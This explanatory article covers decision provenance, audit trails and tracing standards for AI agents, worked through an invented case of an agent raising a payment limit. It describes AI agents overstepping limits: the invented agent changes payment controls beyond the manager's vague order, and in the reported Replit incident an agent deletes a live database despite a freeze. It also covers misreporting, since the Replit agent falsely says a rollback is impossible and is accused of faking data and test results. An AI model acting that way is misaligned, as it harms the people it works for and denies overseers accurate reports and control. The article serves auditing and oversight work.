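# Decision provenance and accountability when AI agents act and change their own workflows

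## What it means to trace an automated decision

Decision provenance is the record of what led to a decision and what followed from it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge proposed the idea in 2018 for computer systems that pass data and decisions to one another. It has a new use now that companies let AI agents approve payments, edit software and rewrite the rules they work by. Anyone who wants to hold a person or company accountable for such an action has to find out which model, data, instruction and authority produced it.

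The following case is invented. A company pays supplier invoices under €5,000 automatically and sends larger ones to a person. When the larger invoices pile up, a manager tells an agent that improves the process to "cut the backlog". That night the agent raises the limit for automatic payment to €20,000, citing an expired policy memo. Four days later a different agent, which approves invoices, misses a duplicate and pays a €14,000 invoice twice.

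### Recording, attributing, auditing

The company has to keep records before anyone knows that something will go wrong. It needs the old and new limits, the time of the change, the manager's words, the memo as the optimising agent retrieved it, and both payments with the data that the approving agent received. If nobody stores a copy of the memo and a clerk later deletes it, the agent's citation will refer to a document that no longer exists.

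Attribution means linking the loss to a cause and to a party, and these can come apart. Among the causes are the raised limit and the missed duplicate. The parties include the manager who gave a vague order, whoever left an expired memo where an agent could find it, whoever gave that agent the right to change a payment limit, and perhaps the vendor of either agent. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, give the causal half an exact form. They define the causal contribution of a party p as

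κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | what happened, with p's relevant decisions neutralised).

Suppose one team maintains the optimising agent and another the approving agent, and a person checking both invoices would have caught the duplicate nine times in ten. Undoing the change of limit lowers the probability of the loss from 1 to 0.1, so the first team's contribution is 0.9. If the limit stays at €20,000 but the approving agent catches the duplicate, the probability falls to 0, so the second team's contribution is 1. The two add up to 1.9 because either correction alone would have been nearly or fully enough to prevent the loss. These causal contributions therefore can't be read as shares of the blame. Hu and colleagues rescale them, count only harms that a party could reasonably have foreseen, and assign any remainder to the institutions that could have closed the gap. They also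 call the contribution, κ, a theoretical anchor that nobody observes directly. In this example, the 0.9 depends on a guess about how often a person would have caught the duplicate, since no reviewer saw the invoices.

Auditing is the examination of the record, preferably by someone who did not help produce it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, the goal, from auditability, the system property that makes the goal reachable, and auditing, the process. In that paper, an auditor tries to establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. An audit can also end without a verdict, because if the record lacks a field on which a rule depends, nobody can tell from the record whether the system kept that rule, however many other events it contains. For example, if the company allows changes of limit only under a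 policy in force, an auditor cannot check compliance from a log that gives the memo's title but no expiry date.

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which more or less follows from their definitions. Their evidence that auditability is practical is weaker, because it comes from their own tools and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

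### Agents, workflows and the records they leave

An agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over several steps. The model only turns input into output. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the input and executes the tool calls that the model requests, such as a database query or a bank transfer. The context is all the input the model had when it produced an output. For the approving agent, this might include the invoice, standing instructions and a list of recent payments. If the harness had left the earlier payment off that list, the model could not have detected the duplicate, and an investigator who examined only the model would miss the cause.

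A workflow is the ordered steps, rules, prompts, tools and settings used to do a task. In a December 2024 engineering post, Anthropic used the word more narrowly, for systems that run models and tools "through predefined code paths" rather than agents, in which the model directs its own process. The broader meaning fits the invoice case better, because the payment limit is part of the workflow whether fixed code or an agent applies it. A workflow update is any lasting change to a workflow, whoever makes it. The new limit of €20,000 is a workflow update, while the two payments are actions within the altered workflow.

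Engineers have standard terms for the records of running software. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to a toolkit for monitoring software, defines a log as a timestamped message from a service or component. The line "automatic payment limit set to 20000", with the time, would be a log. Logs usually lack context, such as where in the program the call came from. A span describes a single operation, with its name, timing and attributes, and a trace links the spans of one request from start to finish. The trace of the optimising agent's run would link the manager's instruction, the memo lookup and the change of setting.

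That trace would still not explain the loss. The invoice case contains at least two runs, four days apart. The trace of the payment run begins when the invoice arrives, so it may not refer to the night the limit changed.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. An *audit trail* must also be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the events around a transaction "from inception to results". A company can have full logs and tidy traces and still have no audit trail, if nobody can work back from the second payment to the memo. Nian and colleagues make the same complaint about monitoring dashboards. A dashboard that shows prompts and tool names but omits approvals and the identity of callers may meet an engineer's needs but not an auditor's.

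### From the model to the pipeline

Recording provenance is a practice older than AI agents. Scientists record where their data came from and how they processed it so that others can reproduce their results. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, proposed using the same methods for accountability. They worried about systems made of other systems. For example, a sensor feeds a predictive model, the model's output goes into a datastore, and another process queries the datastore and passes the result to a further model, which triggers an action. A different organisation may run each part, and it usually can't see what happens beyond that part. A faulty sensor can then cause disruption far away that nobody can trace back to it.

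Singh and colleagues proposed exposing the "decision pipeline", which covers a decision's inputs, nature and downstream effects, as well as the choices people made at design time. Software can store this pipeline as a provenance graph, a structure of typed links between data, activities and responsible parties. They compared the idea to tracking goods through a supply chain, which makes it possible to hold a factory accountable to a manufacturer, and the manufacturer accountable to regulators and consumers. The comparison is a good one, but they recognised that provenance records can affect who is held liable, which gives the organisations that keep them a reason to keep poor records.

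Most technical work on accountability at the time focused on making models fair and explainable. Singh and colleagues considered that work useful at a later stage, because an investigator first has to find out which of many components to examine closely. They added that the law usually requires information about who was involved, broadly what the system does with data, and the risks of using it, rather than a detailed account of how the model works.

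Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, looked beyond data flows to the whole decision-making process, including its human parts, and called the resulting property reviewability. They took the idea from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public body's decision mainly examines how the body reached it, rather than whether the outcome was right. It asks whether the body considered the relevant information and ignored the rest, whether it appeared biased, and whether it handed the decision entirely to someone else. A judge can do most of this without a full account of the official's reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues thought a reviewer could likewise examine much of an automated decision process without an explanation of the model. They wanted records of the system's commissioning (why it exists, what risks the organisation assessed, what it bought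 and from whom), the building of the model, its use in decisions, the consequences, and any later investigation.

They had several reasons for looking beyond the model. Faults in a decision often begin in the system's purpose, its designers' assumptions or the way staff use it. Explanations also tend to shift the work of understanding and contesting a system onto the people subject to its decisions, who seldom chose to deal with it. And a fixation on models can produce what they called unwitting opacity, where an organisation fails to record the human side because it didn't occur to anyone that this would matter. In the invoice case, a perfect explanation of the approving agent's model would cover why it treated two copies of one invoice as separate bills, but would leave out that, until that week, a person would have handled both.

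The two papers come from one research group and share two of their three authors, so the later paper extends the earlier one rather than independently confirming it. Both are conceptual, and neither reports a trial on a working system. Their most practical advice is to record what actually happens, because daily practice drifts from written procedure.

Cobbe and colleagues also warned against recording everything. Storage costs money, detailed records about people endanger their privacy, and too much material can overwhelm a reviewer. They wanted information that is relevant to the likely reviewer, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. This is sensible but hard to apply to agents, because somebody has to guess in advance what the reviewer will ask. Before the double payment, for example, the expiry date of an internal memo would probably have seemed unnecessary to record.

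### Accountability as a relation

None of these records amounts to accountability on its own. Cobbe and colleagues adopted Mark Bovens's definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum (a person or body such as a superior, a court or an audit office). The forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face good or bad consequences. Bovens insisted that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information. For the same reason, he denied that transparency is enough. A company could publish every log it has, and there might still be nobody whose job is to read them and ask questions.

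Bovens was writing about European government and deliberately used "accountability" in a narrow sense. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he distinguished this sense from accountability as a virtue, which we praise in officials who behave openly and fairly. Dubnick and O'Kelly (2019), in *Dissecting the Semantics of Accountability and Its Misuse*, object that his model of actor and forum is too narrow, and point to a looser kind of accountability that develops through everyday exchange between people. They have a point, since two teams that sort out a double payment between themselves are in some sense answering to each other without a forum. The narrow sense has the advantage that one can check for each of its elements.

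The agents in the invoice case don't qualify as actors because, although the approving agent can generate a justification on request, it has nothing to lose. Singh and colleagues write that, legally, people and organisations have to answer, including for machines under their control. So the manager may answer to the finance director, the company to its external auditor, and a vendor to the company under their contract. Each forum needs different material. The finance director will want to know who allowed an agent to change limits, while the vendor's lawyers will care about the software version and the exact input. Philosophers and lawyers speak of a responsibility gap when no person seems to fit the role of actor.

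### What agents add

Cobbe and colleagues dealt mostly with automated decisions like a model scoring a loan application, where the question stays the same from case to case and the answer has a fixed form. An agent's task is more open. According to Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, an agent adapts to intermediate results, so nobody can list its steps beforehand and check them off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability a principle for agents because long chains of actions may be difficult to reconstruct afterwards. It advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, outcomes and the agent's reasoning traces, including the plans it rejected. Where several agents work together, it makes the operator of the layer that coordinates them responsible for keeping their audit trails coherent.

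The older practice of checking each component separately is also less reliable in long chains. Hu and colleagues describe skills (add-on capabilities for an agent) that each pass a safety review but break the rules when an agent combines them. The invoice case is similar. An optimising agent that tunes settings and an approving agent that handles small invoices well might each pass review. But the approving agent's review covered bills under €5,000, and the limit changed after that review.

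An agent can also produce different outputs from the same inputs. An auditor with the stored inputs can usually recompute a credit score and get the same number. But a language model normally picks each next word partly at random, so the approving agent might catch the duplicate if it were rerun with an identical context. A rerun can suggest how likely the mistake was, but to establish what the agent originally did, the company needs a record made at the time.

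The agent's power to edit the process is the largest change. Singh and colleagues and Cobbe and colleagues both separate design from operation, and in their account people do the designing: developers make choices, managers approve them, and the approvals are filed. An optimising agent that raises a payment limit at night makes a design choice during operation, with no manager watching. The company's description of its workflow is then out of date, and a record of the €14,000 payments explains little unless it identifies the version of the rules in force at the time. The company also relies mainly on the agent to explain why the rule changed. The memo is on file because the agent cited it, and the agent may have chosen the €20,000 limit before looking for a memo.

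## What a decision record must contain

A chronological list of events would not explain the €14,000 payment. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026), a review of scientific software, notes that a record showing only that task B followed task A does not explain why the system chose B over C. When a model makes such a choice, Alnasir wants the record to include at least the model version, its input, the rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. In the invoice case, the threshold is €20,000 and the branch is automatic payment rather than human review.

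That minimum suits a model that picks between fixed alternatives. An agent also takes instructions, looks up documents and acts on outside systems, so its record needs more fields.

| Field | Question that has no answer without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and sampling settings | Is the same model likely to make the mistake again? |
| Version of the system prompt and configuration | Which rules applied at that moment? |
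| User instruction, or whatever else started the run | Did the agent do what someone asked, or something more? |
| Documents in the context, with versions | What could the model have known? |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent request, and what came back? |
| Approvals | Who agreed, and to what? |
| Outside effect | What changed in the world, and can anyone undo it? |

Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how random the model's choice of each word is. To rerun the approving agent, an investigator needs both the version and the settings. Even then, results can depend on random seeds and small numerical differences between machines, both of which Alnasir lists as factors in reproducibility.

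The system prompt is the standing text that the harness puts in front of every task. The configuration is everything else set in advance, including the tools the agent may use and the payment limit. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a record format that lists the agent version, model and prompt version as separate entries, which is sensible because a company can change any one of them without changing the others. The company should also keep its own copy of the text of each prompt version. OpenAI will shut down its platform's feature for storing reusable prompts on November 30, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. After that, a record that holds only a reference to such a prompt won't lead to the text.

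The record should quote the instruction word for word. If someone summarises "cut the backlog" as "relax the payment controls", the manager will appear to have ordered the change. The approving agent received no instruction, because the arrival of an invoice triggered it. Vispute and Kadam's format has an entry for the trigger, which in their worked example is a support ticket about failed database connections.

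For documents, Vispute and Kadam store the passages that entered the context rather than all the sources the agent could have searched. Their example keeps the search query, the identifiers of three retrieved passages and the amount of text. The query could matter a lot in the invoice case. A search for "automatic payment limit policy" would suggest that the optimising agent was looking for the rule, while a search for "approval for €20,000 limit" would suggest that it already had the number and wanted support for it. Identifiers alone aren't enough, because somebody may edit or delete the text they refer to.

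For tool calls, the record needs to include the values the software actually sent, since an agent's own account can differ from them. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching in the Montreal region when its tool call specified Ashburn. The results are just as important to record, because they show whether the list of recent payments the approving agent received included the earlier €14,000 payment.

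An approval is hard to interpret unless the record also includes what the approver saw. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a review screen that shows a person the planned action, the agent's rationale and the projected impact. Software then records in a provenance graph whether the person approved, modified or denied the action. The two €14,000 payments had no approver, so their record should include the rule that made approval unnecessary and the rule's version. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether approval wasn't required or was skipped.

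A decision record needs a separate field for an action's effect outside the software, because a payment tool may return "accepted" before the bank has moved any money. Recording the bank's reference numbers also lets an investigator tell two payments from one payment that the software logged twice.

### When a model name is not a version

A company that rents a model from a vendor usually can't inspect or store the model itself. It has the name it sends with each request, and some names are aliases that the vendor can point at a different model. Google offers "latest" names for its Gemini models and points them at each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. In documentation for an earlier generation, Google presented a similar alias as a way to get the newest stable model without changing any code. If the code doesn't change, an investigator will find no trace of the switch in the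 company's history of code changes.

Suppose the approving agent calls its model by an alias, catches every duplicate invoice in a test on Monday, and pays an invoice twice on Friday. If the vendor pointed the alias to a different model on Wednesday, the agent used different models for the test and the double payment, but the company's log lists both under the same name.

A reader also can't tell from the form of a model's name whether it refers to a fixed version. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the model's most recent dated snapshot (a fixed copy), while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot, because the naming scheme changed with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic has told customers that it typically updates aliases within a week of a new release, and it recommends specific versions for production use. Google gives similar advice, although it says only that its stable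 models "usually don't change".

Even if a record names the exact model version, the decision may not be repeatable later, because providers retire old versions. OpenAI will remove gpt-5-2025-08-07 from its service on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. A company that used that snapshot may then be unable to rerun its decisions, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange continued access. An investigation that relies on reruns therefore has a deadline set by the model provider.

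### The W3C PROV model

The fields also need links between them. PROV, a family of standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), supplies a vocabulary for these. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), which sets out the data model, has three basic types:

- An **entity** is a thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An **activity** occurs over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities.
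- An **agent** bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity, or for what another agent does.

Because an entity has fixed aspects, a €5,000 limit and a €20,000 limit are two entities, even if the company thinks of them as one setting that changed. PROV's term "agent" covers people, organisations and any running software, so the manager and the company in the invoice case are agents, as are both AI agents.

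The relations have names in the past tense. Most of them lead from a result back towards its origins:

- *wasGeneratedBy* links an entity to the activity that produced it.
- *used* links an activity to an entity that it drew on.
- *wasDerivedFrom* links an entity to an earlier one that someone transformed, updated or built on to make it.
- *wasAssociatedWith* links an activity to an agent that had a role in it, and can also name the plan that the agent followed.
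- *actedOnBehalfOf* links an agent to another agent that it represents and that keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

In W3C's PROV standard, a plan is a set of intended steps, and W3C gives a workflow as one example. A plan is also an entity, so it can have its own provenance. A PROV graph can therefore record a workflow update without any extension to the standard.

It's easy to confuse *used* with *wasDerivedFrom*. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. W3C doesn't specify how to decide whether one thing derives from another. For delegation, it treats everyone in the chain as responsible in some way but doesn't specify to what degree.

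### Prompts and model calls in PROV-AGENT

PROV has no types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, tool executions and model calls as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. The graph records that a model call *used* a prompt and a model, and that it generated a response. The model's entry includes its name, provider and temperature. Another PROV relation, *wasInformedBy*, links a tool execution to the model calls it depended on. Steps that involve no AI belong to the same graph, so an investigator can trace what led to an agent's decision and what followed from it.

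Souza and colleagues designed the system with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. For each layer of a part, sensor data feeds a physics model, software scores the options for the next layer, and an agent running on GPT-4o picks one. Each choice informs the next, so a mistake can spread through a print that may have thousands of layers. Their example queries trace a decision back to the sensor data, retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, and follow a faulty choice forward to the layers it influenced.

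The paper describes its evaluation as preliminary. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers ran the queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one. Their software recorded only an identifier and a name for each agent, although the data model can also store tool versions and other settings. Their sample code identifies the model only as "gpt-4o", even though OpenAI has issued dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. A graph made this way could connect every prompt to its outcomes and still leave the exact model version uncertain.

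### The graph of the €14,000 payment

With these types, the second payment has a path back to the memo:

1. The payment *wasGeneratedBy* a bank transfer. The transfer *wasAssociatedWith* the approving agent, which *actedOnBehalfOf* the company.
2. The transfer *wasInformedBy* a model call. That call *used* a prompt containing the invoice and a list of recent payments, and it generated the response that approved the payment.
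3. The transfer also *used* the automatic payment limit of €20,000.
4. The €20,000 limit *wasDerivedFrom* the old limit of €5,000 and *wasGeneratedBy* a change of setting four days earlier.
5. The change of setting *wasAssociatedWith* the optimising agent, which *actedOnBehalfOf* the manager.
6. The change *wasInformedBy* another model call, which *used* a prompt containing the manager's words and the text of the memo.

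A company could easily omit the link between the transfer and the limit, because the harness reads the limit as one number in a settings file. Without that link, the graph splits into two unconnected parts, one for each run.

The path has no *wasDerivedFrom* link between the new limit and the memo. The optimising agent had the memo in its context but may not have used it, and only the agent's own citation supports the claim that the limit came from it. PROV can include such a claim without endorsing it. A set of statements can form a *bundle*, which is itself an entity with an author. The company could put the derivation in a bundle attributed to the optimising agent, and the tool calls and times in another attributed to the harness that observed them.

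The graph should represent the expired memo as two entities, one for the policy, which ended on its expiry date, and one for the document, which was still in the archive when the agent found it. PROV marks the end of an entity as its *invalidation*, and W3C counts expiry as one form of this. Nothing can use an entity after its invalidation, so a single expired entity could not show that the agent later read the memo. W3C's example of a happy-hour drinks offer suggests the split, since the voucher may still exist after the offer has ended. With two entities, a program can flag any change of setting that cites a document whose policy had already ended.

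### Available, retrieved and governing records

An archive may hold thousands of documents, of which a search returns four and one has authority over the decision. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, sets out a test that keeps these apart. Let K be the available records and D the ones that the search retrieved. Let G be the records in K that are in effect, authoritative and applicable to the case, and let C be the set that the agent cites as governing its action. The citation is

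- sound if C ⊆ G, meaning that every record the agent cites really does govern;
- complete if G ⊆ C, meaning that the agent leaves out no governing record.

Salas applies completeness where justifying the decision requires every member of G.

Suppose the company's archive contains a current policy under which the finance director must approve any new limit. G then contains that policy and C contains only the expired memo, so the citation fails both tests. The remedy depends on D. If the search never returned the current policy, the company should repair the search. If the search did return it and the agent passed over it, the agent's judgement is at fault. If nobody had filed the current policy, leaving it out would not count against completeness, because Salas defines G as part of the archive.

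"Governing" here is a matter of authority rather than influence. An expired memo can sway a model and still govern nothing.

Salas also tested whether an agent can choose the right action but cite the wrong grounds. He wrote five scenarios and 13 institutional records. In each of three scenarios, one policy governed the decision. No record governed the other two, which were a harmless change to an internal theme and an unresolved proposal involving biometrics. The remaining records were decoys such as drafts, expired waivers and research notes. He ran Phi-4, a small language model from Microsoft, on each scenario with three random seeds, for 15 runs per arrangement.

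Under ordinary retrieval, the model received up to four search results, with explicit instructions to reject the decoys, and produced an action with citations. On the governed path, a separate model call first judged which records applied, and software then tied the decision to those records. Salas tested one version that ran this check only when the model signalled a need for it and another that always ran it.

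| Arrangement | Runs with the expected action | Runs with an unsupported citation |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Governed path, check when signalled | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Governed path, check every time | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The three retrieval arrangements score the same if only the actions are counted. But all six bad citations under ordinary retrieval came from the two scenarios where no policy applied. In every run of the biometric scenario, the model cited a research note that had no authority. Citing the expired memo may be the same kind of error, in which a model that has no authority for a step cites the closest source it can find. The runs without retrieval also show a weakness in the soundness test, because a model that cites nothing passes it automatically.

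The study is small, and Salas wrote the scenarios, the records and the answer key himself. He notes that repeated seeds test whether the output is stable and don't count as new tasks, so the contrast between ordinary retrieval and the governed path rests on two scenarios. After a shared planning step, the governed path also used 40% or 73% more model calls, depending on the version. The extra calls may explain some of the difference, and ordinary retrieval with an independent check on citations might do as well. The results are weak evidence of how often agents miscite in real companies, but a few clear cases are enough to show that a correct action can come with a bad citation.

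### Full text, summaries and fingerprints

Storing every field in full gives an investigator the most to work with, but the space this takes depends heavily on the format. For a stylised ten-step investigation, Vispute and Kadam's preliminary estimate is 25 to 130 kilobytes for their structured record, against about 560 for saving the agent's whole state at every step. Each saved state repeats everything in the earlier ones, so a company can save much of the space by storing each text once and referring to it. Privacy is harder to protect, because an approving agent's context may include names, bank details and correspondence. Vispute and Kadam's design lets a company black out individual fields in records it keeps for longer.

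Summaries take less space and are quicker to read, but a summary of the memo could easily leave out the expiry date. In a separate test by Salas, model-written summaries of a long case history rarely kept all the records behind a later correction.

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a text, and it will almost certainly change if anyone alters the text. It takes up hardly any space and reveals little about a long document. If a clerk deletes a memo the agent read, the fingerprint can confirm that a surviving copy matches what the agent read, but nobody can recover the memo from the fingerprint alone. Fingerprints also hide short values poorly, since anyone can compute the code for, for example, every whole euro amount up to €20,000 and see which one matches.

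The company can choose a different method for each field. The manager's message and the memo are short and irreplaceable, so the company should keep both in full. It can store each version of the system prompt once and put a reference and a fingerprint in every record that depends on it. It can leave suppliers' bank details in the payment system, behind that system's access controls, and put only an identifier in the decision record, much as W3C's example refers to restricted documents. This works only if the payment system keeps the details for at least as long as the company keeps the record.

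## Capturing what an agent did while it runs

Much of the information in a decision record exists only briefly. For example, the harness usually discards a context once the model has responded. Software therefore has to save this information during the run and label it so that an investigator can tell which pieces belong together.

### One payment, from request to storage

In a traced system, the second €14,000 payment would leave its records in these steps:

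1. The invoice arrives. The harness generates a random trace identifier and opens a span for the whole run, called the root span.
2. The harness sends the context to the model and opens a span for that call. This span carries the trace identifier, an identifier of its own, and the identifier of its parent, the root span.
3. The model requests a bank transfer. The harness opens another child span and sends the request to the payment service, attaching the trace identifier and the identifier of the new span.
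4. The payment service reads both identifiers and opens its own span, with the harness's span as parent. If it calls a further service, it passes the trace identifier on.
5. When a span ends, the component that opened it exports it, usually in a batch, to a collector. This program filters the data and forwards it to a database.
6. The database groups the spans by trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree.

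For web requests, the W3C Trace Context standard puts both identifiers in one header, with 32 hexadecimal digits for the trace and 16 for the span. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The root span, *invoke_agent*, has a *chat* span under it for each model call and an *execute_tool* span for each tool call.

### When a component drops the identifier

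If the payment service ignores the identifiers in step 3 and starts a new trace, the record is split into two unlinked traces. The harness's trace contains a request for €14,000 and a reply, and the payment service's trace contains a transfer. An investigator then has to match them by time, amount and supplier, which fails when the same supplier received the same amount twice. The bank's reference number helps if both sides recorded it.

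One faulty component also disconnects every component after it from the trace. If the payment service drops the identifier, a fraud check it calls will join the wrong trace, no matter how carefully the fraud check's developers set up its tracing.

A service run by another company may keep the identifier but export its spans to its own database, where the paying company can't read them. The two companies can then use the identifier to match their records if they agree to compare them, but it doesn't give either company access to the other's records.

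The change of limit and the payment are still in separate traces. To connect them, the company could attach the version of the payment rules to every span of the payment run, then look up the run that produced that version. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the OpenTelemetry specification now includes context-scoped attributes, which a developer sets once and which then appear on every record made within that scope. Attaching the version should become easier once the software libraries implement them.

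### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Tracing tools can exchange data and still use different names for the model, the prompt or the agent's tools. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are meant to standardize these names. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), the group that writes the conventions for generative AI started in April 2024, and its original scope was tracing calls to language models. The group has since added agents and tools.

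The table gives the main rules as of April 2026, from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. An attribute is a named field on a span.

| Span | Required attributes | Required if available | Captured only by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Operation, provider | Requested model | System prompt, input and output messages, tool definitions |
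| Agent run | Operation, provider | Agent's name and version, requested model | System prompt, input and output messages, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Operation | None, apart from the error type after a failure | Arguments and result |

OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate attributes for the model that the software requested and the model that responded. If the company uses an alias, the first attribute may hold only the alias. An investigator needs the second, but OpenTelemetry only recommends it, so a trace can meet every requirement without identifying the model version. The provider attribute can also mislead, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and the tracing software may record OpenAI as the provider instead of the company running the model.

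OpenTelemetry leaves prompts, outputs and tool arguments out of the trace by default because they are often large and sensitive, privacy rules may apply, and the engineers who monitor a system's performance shouldn't necessarily be able to read its users' data. These are good reasons for a monitoring tool, but the default is close to useless for the invoice case. The trace would record how long each model call took and how many tokens (word fragments) it processed, but not the invoice, the list of recent payments or the amount.

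OpenTelemetry offers two alternatives to the default. A company can put the content on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are already met, such as in testing. Or it can store the content separately, under its own access controls, and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this second approach for production systems with large or sensitive content, and it suits a decision record well. As of April, the project had not yet settled on a common format for the references, so one vendor's tools may not be able to follow references written by another's.

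OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a later list of attributes and operations, includes a workflow span, *invoke_workflow*. The list has attributes for the agent's version and the workflow's name, but none for the workflow's version. A trace could therefore identify a run as "supplier payments" without showing whether the process had a €5,000 or a €20,000 limit. A company that lets agents edit workflows needs to add its own attribute for the workflow's version.

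### An unfinished standard

The conventions have the status "Development", and their names can still change. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for them on May 5. Datadog reported that version 1.42.0 of the main conventions moved the definitions there in June, and a notice on the project's website, *Moved*, confirms the new location. Wang (2026) checked the repository on August 21 and reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the status was unchanged and there was no official release. Wang's check is the only source for the lack of a release, and the project may have made one since.

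Records from different months may use different names for the same thing, so an investigator who searches for the new name can miss the old records without warning. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, tools built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format until a user opts into the new one, so two up-to-date tools can produce different formats while both follow the conventions.

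Some teams send older or non-standard data while believing it complies with version 1.37, according to Groves, a Datadog engineer who worked on implementing that version. He writes as a practitioner and doesn't say how many teams do this. Coverage is also uneven because someone has to connect each agent framework to the conventions by hand. That work includes finding suitable places to attach the recording code, mapping the framework's operations to the standard names, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The company should store the version of the conventions with each trace and run a test payment to see which fields arrive.

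### Tool calls through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface between agents and tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "look up supplier" or "send payment", and the harness calls them through an MCP client. One server can serve many agents, so developers don't have to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and tool. But every tool call then crosses a boundary between client and server, where records can be lost in several ways.

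The client can record its request and the server's reply, but not what the server did in between. Suppose a payment server gets no reply from the bank and tries again, and the bank carries out both requests. The bank has then made two transfers, but the client's record contains only one call and one successful reply. Only the server's own record would show that a retry caused the second transfer.

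Some MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with it through a local pipe. The pipe has no web header to hold the trace identifier, so the message itself has to carry it, and the server has to look for it there. OpenTelemetry has conventions for this, with spans for the client and the server. The attributes in its *MCP* include the method, the protocol version and the address of a resource. Wang warns that not every MCP implementation follows these conventions.

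Tracing software can also record the same action twice. OpenTelemetry asks general AI tracing software to record tool calls unless other software reliably does so, and allows MCP tracing software to record them as well. If both do, one payment may appear as two spans. Anyone investigating a suspected double payment would have to check whether the spans carry the same tool call identifier before drawing conclusions from the number of spans.

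A trace can also omit the tool's description. The model chooses among tools by the names and descriptions that the server supplies, and the server's owner can change them. OpenTelemetry makes tool definitions optional and advises against capturing them by default, because they can be large. If someone deleted a warning to check for duplicates from the description of "send payment", a default trace would not show the change. The company can store tool descriptions the same way as system prompts, once per version.

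### Four places to record

A company can record an agent's actions at four points: the harness, the gateway (a service that routes the company's calls to models and tools), the tool connection and the operating system. Wang compares the first two. Vispute and Kadam compare the agent's own account with records from the last two.

| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
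|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Stated aims, interpretations, changes of plan | Whatever the agent omits or gets wrong | The agent, while writing it |
| The harness | The full context, tool requests and replies, approvals | What happens inside a tool or another company's service | Its developers and operators, and any agent with permission to edit it |
| A gateway | Model and tool traffic that passes through it, including the requested and the served model | Steps inside the application, and calls that take another route | Whoever runs the gateway, possibly a vendor |
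| The operating system | Commands and file changes on that machine | The purpose of an action, and its effects elsewhere | The machine's administrators |

The harness is the natural place to capture most of a decision record, because only it handles the complete context. The other capture points are more valuable as checks on the harness. An agent that can rewrite its own workflow may also have permission to change the harness's logging settings, so the company needs at least one record that the agent can't write to. A gateway can keep that record. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway, says that a gateway alone doesn't produce a complete agent trace, and this is more believable because it doesn't help TrueFoundry sell its product.

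None of the four establishes that money moved. For that, the company needs a statement from the bank, which has no part in running the agent.

An incident at Replit, which offers an AI coding agent and hosts the software it builds, shows how unreliable an agent's own account of its actions can be. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application on Replit, wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with invented data and misreporting test results. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

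The deletion is well supported, since the user and the company agree on it. The public evidence for what the agent wrote comes mostly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The statement about the rollback was false, but nothing shows whether the agent checked and misreported the answer or never checked. A harness log would settle that because it would record any query about backups, along with the actual output of the tests.

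### The Agent Execution Record

Vispute and Kadam, who work on Oracle's cloud service, propose a way to keep the agent's account and test it against other evidence. Their Agent Execution Record has five files per run. The first identifies the agent, what triggered it and the authority it acts under. The others hold the successive plans, the steps, the final verdict with its evidence, and administrative data such as duration and cost.

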